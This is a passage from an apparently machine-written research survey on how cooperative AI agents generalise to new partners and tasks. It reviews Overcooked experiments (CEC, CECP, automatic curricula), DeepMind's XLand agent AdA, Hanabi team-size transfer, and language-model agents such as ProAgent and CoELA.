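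In the simpler of the two demonstration kitchens, varied starting states still helped a lot, raising the average score with other agents from 36 to 112, compared with about 170 in self-play. In the simpler kitchen with delivery feedback, they raised it only from −81 to −55, while the same agents scored 161 with copies of themselves. Other-play did better there but averaged −3. The corridor calculation would suggest this result. An onion on the counter could stand for either recipe, and even an agent that has seen onions on counters in many games can't know which recipe an unfamiliar partner means until it makes a delivery, sees whether it was right, and adjusts.

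### New partners and new tasks

Nearly all the experiments on conventions, and the Overcooked experiment on coverage, change the partner but keep the task the same, so they give only indirect evidence about what happens when the kitchen or the recipe changes.

Conventions matter least when the task is new but the partner is not. Two copies of a policy keep the same conventions in an unfamiliar kitchen, so they are unlikely to disagree about which side to pass on. If they fail there, the cause is probably something else, and other-play's relabelings wouldn't help them cook a soup they have never made. An agent that meets a new partner and a new task at once can suffer from both mismatched conventions and a policy that doesn't fit the task.

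The range of situations covered in training matters for both new partners and new tasks, but to different degrees. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later study of the effect seen in the icy maze, distinguishes unusual paths through a familiar environment from environments with new rewards, observations or dynamics. An unfamiliar partner in a kitchen used for training mostly causes unusual paths, and starting training games from more varied states is a natural remedy. A new layout puts the agent in states that no game in the old kitchen could have reached, so the designer has to include other kitchens in training. When the rules change, even familiar states can require different actions.

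Uncertainty about the task increases as the training set narrows. An agent that has practised in 200 kitchens has some evidence about how kitchens vary, but one that has practised in a single kitchen has almost none, so it has little basis for deciding what to check in a new one. Most of premise 2's support for the claim about new tasks therefore depends on the training being narrow. More varied training should reduce the problems of coverage and uncertainty if the network's inputs and outputs fit the new tasks, but that alone wouldn't let an agent know which convention a stranger follows.

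## Whether training on many tasks removes the weakness

Several groups have tested whether more varied training helps by using a program to generate the tasks. Their results range from near-perfect transfer to almost none, and much of the difference seems to depend on how closely the test tasks resemble the training tasks.

### The Dual Destination game

Jha and colleagues began with the toy game in which two players must stand on different green squares. It takes place on a small grid without walls. Every step costs 1 point, and every step that the players spend on different green squares earns 3. In the fixed version of the game, both squares are equally far from both players, so distance doesn't settle who should go where. A player that responds perfectly to its partner needs three steps to reach its square and then gains 2 points on each of the remaining 97:

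$$3\times(-1)+97\times 2=191$$

A pair that started on the squares would earn 200. The perfect player, which the researchers call an oracle, earns 191, so its normalised score is 191/200, or 0.955.

The researchers trained some agents in the fixed game by plain self-play, using a version of PPO called IPPO. They trained others by fictitious co-play (FCP), a standard way to train an agent with diverse partners. FCP first trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies at several stages of training. It then trains a new agent to do well with all these copies. The researchers' own method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), uses ordinary self-play but moves the players and the green squares at the start of each game. They excluded the fixed game from CEC's training.

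The self-play agents failed with partners from other training runs, even in the fixed game they had practised. FCP agents coped with unfamiliar partners in that game but failed when its squares were rearranged. CEC agents had never played the fixed game, but they scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in it and 0.966 in 100 new arrangements. The CEC agents had trained for no longer than the self-play agents.

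Moving the squares helps CEC agents work with new partners, even though each agent trains only with a copy of itself. This is probably because a habit such as "red goes up" is useless when the squares are side by side, so the agents do better by watching each other. Memory also seems to matter, since CEC never reached a positive score without a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

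The benefit shrank when the researchers added two pink squares and let the players score on either colour. Moving the squares gives an agent no reason to drop the convention "always go to green", which works wherever they are. With unfamiliar partners in the fixed arrangement, CEC scored only 0.404, though this was still better than population-based training (0.251) and self-play (0.083), both of which had practised in that arrangement.

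### A generator for kitchens

To repeat the experiment in Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that builds kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five original layouts. It then puts a pot, an onion pile, a plate pile and a serving area where at least one cook can reach them, and adds a second set of these objects on other walls. In the two layouts with a dividing wall, it starts the cooks on opposite sides. It rotates about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and pads all of them to nine tiles by nine. If the objects end up in the same places as in one of the original layouts, it discards the kitchen and tries again.

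The program can produce about $1.16\times10^{17}$ kitchens. Training for 3 billion steps would amount to 7.5 million games of 400 steps each, so an agent would hardly ever see the same kitchen twice and couldn't succeed by memorising routes.

For comparison, the researchers trained separate IPPO, FCP and E3T agents in each original kitchen. E3T, short for Efficient End-to-End Training, is a form of self-play that mixes random moves into the partner's behaviour and trains an extra network to predict what the partner will do. All methods trained for the same number of steps.

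In 100 new kitchens from the generator, FCP and E3T scored zero, while CEC agents delivered soups with partners from other training runs. CEC agents also did better than the other three methods in the five original kitchens, averaging 130.51, even though only the other agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

The zeros show that practising with many partners in one kitchen doesn't prepare an agent for another kitchen. The comparison doesn't test whether partner diversity helps agents that train in several kitchens, because every FCP and E3T agent trained in only one. The CEC agents might all have picked up the same habit, such as always walking clockwise, so the researchers also paired agents trained by different methods. In those pairings, CEC agents did about as well as the population-based agents.

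CEC agents easily lost some of their ability to handle many kitchens. The researchers trained them for another 100 million steps in one original kitchen, which added about 3% to their training. This improved their scores with unfamiliar partners in that kitchen, but their average score in the 100 generated kitchens was 41.73, lower than that of CEC agents without the extra training.

### Playing with people

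Eighty people then played short games with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. CEC agents scored higher with them than IPPO or FCP agents, but E3T agents scored highest. The human partners were new to both CEC and E3T agents, but only the E3T agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. E3T would therefore still be the better choice for someone who needs an agent for one known kitchen.

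The players nevertheless rated CEC agents as the most adaptable and consistent and the least frustrating, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the same tendency to give way explains the lower scores, because an agent that yields to a person with a poor plan ends up following that plan. People also played with IPPO and FCP agents from other kitchens. These agents were nearly useless, and people found them the most frustrating of all.

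### Test kitchens from outside the generator

The same program generated the training kitchens and the 100 "unseen" kitchens, and it takes its walls from the five original layouts. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder test. Its program builds training kitchens by placing walls, pots, onions and other objects on an empty grid, without access to the test layouts.

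Random placement produces many useless kitchens, so the researchers tried several methods that choose kitchens to suit the learner's current ability. This approach is known as unsupervised environment design. It usually relies on an estimate of regret, the gap between the best possible score in a kitchen $\theta$ and the score of the current policy $\pi$:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=\max_{\pi^*}V_\theta(\pi^*)-V_\theta(\pi)$$

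Here $V_\theta$ is the expected score in that kitchen. High regret means the agent still has a lot to learn there. Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so every method has to approximate it.

Each agent trained for about 400 million steps and then played with its own copy in two sets of test kitchens. One set contained the five original layouts. The other contained 32 further layouts, most of them mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a simple square room. With the best of three network designs, the average scores were:

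| Method | Source of the training kitchens | Original kitchens | Further kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Random placement | 4.21 | 13.1 |
| Prioritised level replay | Random placement, with repeats of useful kitchens | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | Small edits to earlier kitchens | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | A second network that learns to design kitchens | 13.12 | 19.9 |
| Oracle | The five original kitchens | 216.76 | |

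Even PAIRED delivered an average of less than one 20-point soup per game in the original kitchens, while the oracle delivered almost eleven. PAIRED delivered at least two soups in only 14.6% of games. With unfamiliar partners, it often did little better than an agent that moved at random.

The oracle used the same network, so a single policy of this size can handle all five kitchens when it trains in them. The problem was the training. About a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to solve, and many of the others required long, inefficient routes. The automatic methods also drifted toward simple, open rooms, whereas the agents did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or objects far apart. These agents also had less than a seventh as many training steps as the CEC agents, which probably hurt their performance.

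In a 2025 revision of their study, Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained the CEC agents and tested them in the 32 further kitchens. The average score was 0.46, or about one soup in 43 games. They conclude that CEC learns brittle strategies tied to the five original layouts. Their general criticism is fair, since a test on new kitchens from the training program can't show how agents perform in kitchens outside that program's range. But this result needs replication, because they describe the retraining as only a preliminary analysis and the score is strangely low for agents that can cook in kitchens they have never seen.

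*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with an automatic curriculum. The researchers generated 6,000 small kitchens and used a path-finding algorithm to make sure that the cooks could reach everything they needed. Their method chooses a kitchen and a partner together, favouring combinations in which the agent currently scores badly, regardless of its regret. The partners are earlier versions of the agent.

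Suppose a team scores 160 out of a possible 200 in one kitchen and 30 out of a possible 60 in another. Selecting the kitchen with the highest regret would pick the first (40 against 30), while selecting the lowest score would pick the second, where the team gets a smaller share of the possible score. The low-score rule needs the solvability check because it would otherwise pick impossible kitchens. An exact measure of regret would avoid them, since their regret is zero.

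When paired with a program that imitates human play, You and colleagues' agents did better in five unfamiliar kitchens than agents trained with three other methods of choosing training kitchens. One of those methods, prioritised level replay, also improved in all five kitchens when it chose training kitchens by low scores instead of regret. These results suggest that some of the failure in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge came from the choice of training kitchens, but they don't measure how far the agents still fall short of one that has practised in the test kitchen.

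### Varying the partner as well

Jha and colleagues combined variety in kitchens with variety in partners by adding E3T's random partner moves to CEC. The average score in the original kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. In the 100 generated kitchens, the combined method scored 58.13, which was higher than the agents with extra training in one kitchen but not high enough to justify combining the two. The researchers suspected that the noisy partners made learning harder and that a larger network or longer training might fix this.

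Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a combination that works. They call it cross-environment co-play (CECP), and it has two stages:

1. Several agents train separately by self-play in generated kitchens, exactly as in CEC. The researchers save versions of six of them from early, middle and late in training, which gives a pool of partners with different habits and different levels of skill.
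2. A new agent trains with partners from this pool, again in generated kitchens. The partners no longer learn.

The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game. Its recurrent network compresses everything it has seen into a list of numbers, $z_t$, and a second part of the network uses $z_t$ and the agent's own action $a_t$ to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$. Training maximises the score minus a penalty for bad predictions:

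$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m,\,p}\big[S(p,\pi,m)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $m$ is a kitchen, $p$ is a partner from the pool, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The next state depends partly on the partner's actions, which the network isn't given in advance, so it has to predict those actions to predict the state well. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the agents' scores with unfamiliar partners.

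The most informative experiment used a foraging game in which two players must meet at the same one of two goals. Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of familiar and new partners with familiar and new goal positions. All the methods did well when the partner and the goal positions were both familiar. Self-play and FCP failed when the goals moved. CEC did well at new positions with a familiar partner, but its score dropped with a new partner, and when both were new it scored about half as much as CECP.

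This seems to contradict the Dual Destination result, where varying the positions was enough to make agents work well with strangers. Both findings can be true if varying the environment removes only the conventions that depend on particular positions. A rule such as "meet at the upper goal" works almost anywhere, so two copies of an agent can rely on it in every training game and still fail to coordinate with an agent that learned to meet at the lower goal. The drop in CEC's score when there were both green and pink squares also fits this explanation. Some conventions survived in Overcooked as well. In the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, some CEC agents carrying an onion preferred to set off clockwise and others counterclockwise.

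Jha and colleagues were therefore right that varying the environment can improve coordination with strangers more than varying partners in one environment does. But the foraging experiment is good evidence that varying the environment isn't enough.

It is less clear why this combination succeeded when the earlier one failed. E3T makes a partner less predictable by adding random moves, while the partners in CECP's pool follow policies that an agent can learn to recognise. CECP also had the prediction task and far more training in total. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, so the six partners and the final agent took about 21 billion, seven times as many as a single CEC agent. By the researchers' own measure, the pool was about as varied as FCP's and less varied than those of two methods designed to maximise variety.

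CECP also beat the other methods in the five original Overcooked kitchens and in 100 generated ones. In a study with 73 people, again in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, it earned the highest scores of six methods, and players rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. This is a stronger result than CEC's because four of the other methods had trained in the test kitchen and CECP had not. However, the study did not include E3T, which had beaten CEC in the earlier human study, so we don't know whether CECP matches the best specialist.

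### New rules and larger teams

All these kitchens have the same rules, reward and recipe, and differ only in where things are placed. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that onions are the only ingredient in the five standard layouts, so an agent has to work out where its partner is going but never what its partner is cooking. That study uses a version of Counter Circuit with tomatoes and three possible recipes, in which an agent has to infer the partner's recipe from the contents of the pot and the dispenser that the partner visits. An agent trained on kitchens from the onion-only generator gets no practice at inferring recipes, however many kitchens it sees.

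Researchers at DeepMind had already varied much more than layout. Their paper *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which each task combines a game, a physical landscape and a set of other players. The games range from fully competitive to fully cooperative. The agent's input includes its goal, written in a simple artificial language.

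*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules that vary between tasks. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some tasks hide part or all of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. There are more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The agent, called AdA, plays the same task several times in a row and keeps its memory between attempts, while its weights stay fixed. AdA learned this in-context adaptation from reward, without pretraining on language.

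AdA improved with repeated attempts on more than 80% of new single-player tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. A separate version trained for 70 billion steps on both single-player and cooperative tasks, with earlier versions of itself as partners, and improved on almost 90% of new cooperative tasks. In one of these, two copies had to pass objects over a wall, and they learned to divide the work after several attempts.

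These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that learning from reward necessarily produces a policy that works in only one task. They also show that transfer can require a lot of variety in the training tasks. Increasing the number of available tasks from 200 million to 25 billion still improved AdA's scores on new tasks, especially the ones it found hardest. Agents trained on tasks chosen uniformly at random also did much worse than agents whose training left out tasks that were too easy or too hard. Prioritised level replay, which was nearly useless in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, gave the best results for AdA, but the cooperative version of AdA trained for 175 times as many steps as the agents in that challenge.

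There is much less evidence about partners. The team tested AdA with a copy of itself and with a partner that acted at random. On 216 cooperative tasks that one player could also solve alone, two copies did far better than AdA with the random partner. This shows that the copies helped each other, but an unfamiliar but competent partner with different habits would have been a better test of cooperation.

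The new tasks also came from the same system of rules as the training tasks, except the hand-designed ones, which still used the same objects and controls. AdA failed at one hand-designed task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. So AdA could handle a rule it had never seen, as long as the rule was of a familiar kind.

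Sudhakar and colleagues studied changes in team size in Hanabi. Their text-reading agent, R3D2, can play in a team of any size because it scores each legal move from its description. They trained specialists for teams of two, three, four and five players, and one generalist on all four sizes. With the same amount of training as each specialist, the generalist learned to play competitively at every size. It also cooperated better than the specialists with agents trained by other algorithms, perhaps because its training included a wider range of play.

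The researchers tested transfer between team sizes by mixing players who had trained in games of different sizes. A four-player team, for example, might contain one player from four-player games and three from two-player games. These teams did well, and agents trained in larger games were generally more capable. However, every mixed team included at least one player who had trained at that team size, so the results don't show how a team would do if all its players had trained at other sizes. In a related comparison, with different partners as fixed teammates, the specialist did better in two-player games and the generalist did better in five-player games.

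R3D2 contains a small pretrained language model, and its flexibility might come from what that model learned from text. To test this, the researchers trained a copy whose language model started with random weights, and it learned considerably more slowly. The pretrained weights weren't enough by themselves, since R3D2 learned well only when training also updated them frequently. In this case, it seems that pretraining gave R3D2 a head start on reading the descriptions and that R3D2 became skilled at Hanabi by playing it.

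None of these experiments tested an agent in a game with different controls or a different kind of goal. R3D2 could in principle take a text description of Overcooked as input, but it has not been trained to choose good moves in that game. Training on a wider range of tasks has produced agents that handle new layouts, rules and team sizes, but each agent handles only the kinds of change that its designers built into the training tasks.

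### When agents learn about their partners

Variety in training also has to affect the reward, or the agent may ignore that variety. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, demonstrated this in Overcooked with partners who were fast at some jobs and slow at others. The jobs were putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup, and a slow partner had to wait several steps between moves. The learning agent had an extra action that told its partner which job to do, but it was never told how fast the partner was, and only the shared reward encouraged it to find out.

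After training with many such partners, the agents usually gave each new partner the job that partner was faster at. These agents delivered more soup than either agents without memory or agents trained with only one partner. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game for one with the opposite strengths, deliveries slowed, then recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The classifier became more accurate as the game went on, so the agent was learning the speeds during play. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with the same variety of partners, but these agents could not assign jobs. Their memories contained much less information about the partner's speeds, less even than the memories of agents that had met only one partner. Training with many kinds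 of partner had taught them little about speed, apparently because they could not do much with the information.

Zhang and colleagues could tell from a CECP agent's internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, but they couldn't do this with a CEC agent. This may be because a CEC agent trains only with a copy of itself, which is always equally skilled, so tracking its partner's skill wouldn't increase its reward.

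CECP agents also used the information to adapt to their partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, an agent holds an onion while one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot and leave the partner to add the last one, but with a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the farther pot and complete a soup itself.

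Mon-Williams and colleagues tested only one game, and direct command over a partner is an unusually strong form of influence. The CECP agents had no such command and still learned to track their partners' skill, so it can't be the only reason to learn about a partner. For CECP, it may have been enough that the best place for an onion depended on who would bring the next one.

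## What a language-model agent brings to an unfamiliar task

Premise 3 is that language models have broad pretraining and that a user can describe a task to them in words. But when a language-model agent copes with a new task, the reason could be any of five things: a text interface that suits every task; rules and goals stated in words; pretrained knowledge of objects, roles and human habits; inference about a partner during play; or conversation with that partner. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could have some of these too.

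### An order for mushroom soup

Suppose a counter divides a kitchen in two. The agent works on the left, with the onions and the pot, and its partner works on the right, with the plates and the serving area. They have only ever made soup from three onions. Then the owner installs a mushroom dispenser on the right and adds a soup of two mushrooms and one onion to the menu, but gives the recipe only to the agent.

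The six actions of a policy trained only in the old kitchen are enough for the new task, since "interact" picks up a mushroom just as it picks up an onion. But the policy's network has no input for mushrooms or for the new order, so the agent will probably keep filling the pot with onions.

The designer could have prepared for new orders by training on several recipes and showing the network the current one, as Gessler and colleagues did in some of their kitchens. *NestRL* (2026) uses a kitchen with six ingredients and three recipes: lettuce with onion, potato with broccoli, and tomato with carrot. Agents earn 1 point for each step of progress on a recipe and 10 for a finished dish. If a customer orders lettuce with carrot, both ingredients are familiar, but no training game rewarded putting them on the same plate. An agent trained on dozens of pairings might have learned to combine whatever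 the order lists, but it is unlikely to learn this from three. If an ingredient is new, the agent needs retraining, and the sentence "two mushrooms and one onion" can't shorten it because the network doesn't take sentences as input.

A language-model agent could handle the order like this:

1. It reads a description of the kitchen, which includes the recipe, the position of the new dispenser, the contents of the pot, what each cook is holding and the available actions.
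2. It infers that it needs two mushrooms, that the counter blocks its way to them, and that its partner will have to pass them over.
3. It says, "Please put two mushrooms on the middle counter. I'll add the onion."
4. It chooses "pick up onion" and then "put onion in pot", and a path-finding program walks it there.
5. It watches what its partner does. If a plate arrives instead of a mushroom, it asks again.

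*Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a benchmark for cooperating language models, includes a very similar case with two cooks, Bob and Alice. The agent playing Bob read that the recipe began with a bell pepper, worked out that Bob couldn't reach the dispenser, and asked Alice to put a pepper on the counter. The agent playing Alice planned exactly the actions requested. In other cases, the request or the response failed.

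Before a language-model agent can make mushroom soup, an engineer still has to write the recipe into the prompt, add mushrooms to the code that describes the kitchen, and add "pick up mushroom" to the list of actions. If the description of the kitchen leaves out the mushrooms, the language model has no more information about them than the trained network does.

### Telling the five sources apart

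Each source could help with different changes, and each calls for a different test.

| Source | Changes it could help with | A test of whether it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text interface | New rules, team size or game | Give a reinforcement-learned agent the same text |
| Rules and goals in words | New rules or game | Keep the rules but replace familiar names with meaningless ones |
| Knowledge from pretraining | New layout, rules or partner | Keep the familiar names but leave out the rules |
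| Inference about the partner | New partner | Change the partner's behaviour during a game |
| Conversation | New partner, rules or team size | Block the messages |

The text interface is the easiest of these to give to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, as Sudhakar and colleagues did in Hanabi. But a text interface alone doesn't make an agent play well. When the same researchers prompted GPT-4 with a description of the game and the legal moves, it rarely scored more than 3 or 4 points out of 25, although the later o3-mini did much better.

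The best evidence on rules stated in words comes from Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language and asked what would happen after a series of moves. In some versions they replaced meaningful names, such as "capture", with random strings, numbered placeholders or unrelated dictionary words, without changing the logic of the rules. The table shows how often three of the models gave the exact state of the game after five moves.

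| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 59% | 39% |
| Random strings | 64% | 41% | 8% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58% | 43% | 8% |
| Unrelated dictionary words | 52% | 31% | 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of these 2025 models, kept most of its accuracy without familiar names, so it must have been working largely from the rules. GPT-OSS lost most of its accuracy. Replacing the names with dictionary words reduced accuracy more than replacing them with gibberish, probably because the words' ordinary meanings conflicted with their roles in the game.

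Background knowledge can also override the rules. In a farming game, the written rules omitted that a player who buys one commodity loses the one already held. The two Gemini models predicted the game as if that rule were included. In the mushroom kitchen, a model might try to chop the mushrooms first because cooks usually do, even if the pot accepts them whole. These tests measured prediction, though, and a model that predicts a game well may still play it badly.

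An agent may have the relevant knowledge but not use it. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested whether small language models understood 111 reworded names for household objects. Given a full list of the possible objects, models with at least 7 billion parameters misunderstood only a small fraction of the names. If an agent using one of these models fails to fetch an object with a reworded name, it is more likely that the agent hasn't found the object yet or hasn't connected it with the instruction than that it misunderstood the name.

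Inference about a partner doesn't require language either. *CooT* (2025) trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to coordinate in context in Overcooked, and the agents that learned how fast their partners were did so from reward alone. There are even language-model agents that leave this job to a separate program. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built an agent that keeps a probability $b(\psi)$ for each skill $\psi$ that its partner might be carrying out, such as fetching a plate. It updates these probabilities from the partner's recent actions:

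$$b_{\text{new}}(\psi)\propto b_{\text{old}}(\psi)\prod_{l}\pi(a_l\mid o_l,\psi)$$

Here $\pi(a_l\mid o_l,\psi)$ is the probability that a partner carrying out skill $\psi$ takes action $a_l$ in situation $o_l$. The agent has no access to its partner's policy, so it estimates this probability with its own low-level controller.

Suppose the partner in the mushroom kitchen can fetch only plates or mushrooms, and has so far fetched plates three times and mushrooms never. The method adds one to each count, which gives starting probabilities of 0.8 for plates and 0.2 for mushrooms. The partner then takes two steps toward the mushrooms. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.8 if the partner is fetching mushrooms and 0.2 if it is fetching a plate. The weights become 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128 for mushrooms and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 for plates, so the probability of mushrooms rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent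 should now leave room in the pot for two mushrooms.

Goel and colleagues point out that an agent can update its estimate of its partner and still carry on with a plan it made under the old estimate. Their agent therefore drops its current skill when the partner's actions contradict a confident estimate. In two Overcooked layouts, this reduced how often the agent read its partner correctly but still did the wrong job. Simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could earn similar rewards, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game.

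A language-model agent can learn things through conversation that it can't observe, such as a private convention or a recipe that only one cook has read. This requires a partner that understands the messages, and an Overcooked policy trained without a communication channel can't process a request for mushrooms.

### ProAgent

Two systems from 2023 did much to make the case for language-model agents. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ProAgent*, described an Overcooked agent that works with its partner without speaking to it. Before the game, the language model receives a "knowledge library" with the task, the rules and, optionally, worked examples. The published template has room for 40 example scenes, each with an analysis and the desired choice of skill. During the game, code turns the state into sentences such as "Player 0 holds one onion", and four modules choose and carry out the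 next move:

- The Planner, which is the language model, analyses the scene, predicts what the partner intends and chooses a skill, such as filling a dish with soup.
- The Verificator checks whether the skill is possible. If it isn't, the language model works out which precondition failed and plans again.
- The Controller turns the skill into individual moves with a path-finding algorithm.
- The Memory stores the knowledge library and recent events.

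Another mechanism, Belief Correction, compares the partner's predicted intention with what the partner did. If the prediction was wrong, the mechanism replaces it or marks it as wrong.

The researchers paired ProAgent and five kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning with one another in the five original kitchens, for five games per pairing. ProAgent had the highest average in every kitchen from one starting position and in three of the five from the other. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 126 from the first position, compared with 96 for the best alternative. Its clearest loss was in Forced Coordination, where it averaged 31 from the second position, compared with 62 for the best alternative. When paired with models that imitate human players, ProAgent did best in four of the five kitchens.

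The gains came partly from making the model reason before acting. In Cramped Room, ProAgent scored 204 with both the analysis and the prediction of the partner's intention, 184 without the prediction, and 100 when the model had to name a skill immediately. The prediction added only 20 points, far less than the analysis, though coordination is simpler in Cramped Room than in the other kitchens.

The result is impressive because ProAgent had not trained in these kitchens or with these partners. But the recipe in every kitchen was the familiar onion soup, so the experiment is evidence about new partners and, to some extent, new layouts, not about new recipes.

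### CoELA

*Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies household tasks in which two agents see only part of a home and talking takes time. Its agent, CoELA, has five modules. The Perception module uses a trained image-recognition network to find objects. The Memory module stores a map, the progress of the task, past actions and messages, and the code for carrying out plans. The Communication module uses a language model to draft a message. The Planning module, also a language model, chooses from a list of currently possible plans, which includes sending that message. The Execution module turns the chosen plan into movements.

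In one test, agents had to carry scattered objects to a goal location within 3,000 frames. In the other, they did chores such as setting a table, and the researchers counted the steps they took. CoELA ran on GPT-4. The agents it was compared with were mostly planners that combined search or hand-written rules with conventional navigation.

| Team | Objects delivered | Steps to finish chores |
|---|---|---|
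| One planner alone | 43% | 111 |
| Two planners | 61% | 75 |
| Planner and CoELA | 69% | 59 |
| Two CoELA agents | 71% | 57 |

A planner did better with CoELA as a teammate than with a second copy of itself, although nobody had told CoELA how the planner worked. The researchers ran the teams with CoELA only once because of the cost, so small differences in the table mean little. Eight people also did the chores with different partners, and they rated their trust in CoELA at 6.3 out of 7 when it could talk and 4.7 when it couldn't.

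CoELA's performance depended heavily on the language model. Two CoELA agents delivered only 53% of the objects when they used Llama 2 instead of GPT-4. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on a small set of good games raised this to 70%, but fine-tuning is further training on the task, so the 70% doesn't count as transfer from pretraining alone.

### What later systems kept

Newer designs have mostly kept the division between a language model that chooses what to do and ordinary code that does it. *Improving Cooperation in Collaborative Embodied AI* (2025) keeps all five of CoELA's modules and experiments with the prompts for planning and communication. Goel and colleagues keep the language model as planner but no longer use it to track the partner. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead has the language model write decision trees that predict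 the partner's behaviour and choose the agent's actions. These trees can run during play without querying the model at every step.

*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) drops most of the written description of the kitchen. Models must find the pots and dispensers in an overhead picture with a grid drawn over it. The prompt still supplies the recipes, and the game engine still moves the cooks. One model controls both cooks through separate calls, so the benchmark tests the division of labour but not understanding of an independent partner. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a low reasoning setting, did best of five models, completing 35% of the orders in 20 kitchens.

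### How much of the work the scaffold does

One objection to these results is that engineers had already solved much of the task for the agents. ProAgent's success rate over 100 steps fell to 20% without its Verificator, and CoELA struggled to finish any task without its Execution module. CoELA's prompt also began the dialogue with two ready-made messages to encourage useful conversation. Some behaviour that looks like adaptation came from ordinary code. When ProAgent's Planner had no clear goal, its Controller made random moves, which helped to break deadlocks with partners that behaved rigidly.

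CoELA's use of conventional code for navigation is a serious reason not to credit the language model with the whole result. The language model probably still contributed something, because CoELA's main competitors also had conventional navigation code. The systems differed most in how they made high-level decisions, and there the language model did better than search or hand-written rules.

Jiao and colleagues tested the effect of the written instructions by cutting the prompt from about 3,600 words to about 440. The short prompt kept the menu, recipes, scoring, action names and grid labels, which is roughly what a human player would know. It left out the strategy advice, the descriptions of the equipment and the information about what the other cook was doing. GPT-6 Astra's completed orders fell from 31 to 21 out of 80, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 10 to 3. The other three models'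 results changed very little. With one run per kitchen, neither drop was statistically significant. Even with the short prompt, GPT-6 Astra completed more orders than a hand-written program that knew the exact position of every piece of equipment (26% against 21%). So a detailed prompt may help some models a lot, but it doesn't account for all of their ability.

A scaffold that stays the same across tasks, like the generic one Rodionov describes, would be a more complete answer. How much of a scaffold written for one game has to change depends on the new task. Adding mushroom soup takes a few lines of text and code, which is a real advantage over another round of training. Moving ProAgent from Overcooked to Hanabi would require new rules, examples, skills, state descriptions and a new Controller.

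### Whether the task is really unfamiliar

Another objection is that language models may have learned about these games from their training data. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, give the example of Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to explore Minecraft. GPT-4 already had the information that zombies drop rotten flesh, which a human newcomer would have to discover. Overcooked is also a popular game with a large research literature, so a model tested "zero-shot" on it may still have been trained on text about it.

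Disguising a game helps to measure how much a model's play depends on recognizing it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) changed the descriptions of simple games such as tic-tac-toe but kept the possible moves the same. Models named the original game in their reasoning much less often under heavy disguises than under mild ones, yet played about equally well. Recognition seems to have made little difference in those games, although the models made mistakes even in tic-tac-toe.

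Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues give every object a new random label in each game. Their agents must open locked doors, either by searching repeatedly for keys or by discovering that two of the objects they find combine into a machine that makes keys. Larger models generally won more often, but some were less likely to build the machine when they held the right parts. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent's skill at using familiar tools may therefore be a poor guide to how well it discovers new ones.

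Small changes to a known game can also show whether a model is relying on memory. Soup takes 20 steps to cook in the standard Overcooked environment, but only 5 in the rules that *VS-Bench* (2025) gives its models. A model that relied on its memory of the standard version would wait 15 steps too long. New kitchens don't always prevent models from relying on memory. DuoCook's kitchens are new 3D scenes, but their layouts come from levels of the commercial game. A model is less likely to have seen randomly generated tasks before, especially if they use unfamiliar names and rules.

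This objection matters less if the claim is that the agent can help in an ordinary kitchen. What the model already knows about mushrooms is useful there, and hiding that knowledge would make the test less realistic. But a good score in a famous game is weak evidence that the agent could handle a game nobody has written about.

### Knowing the task and working together

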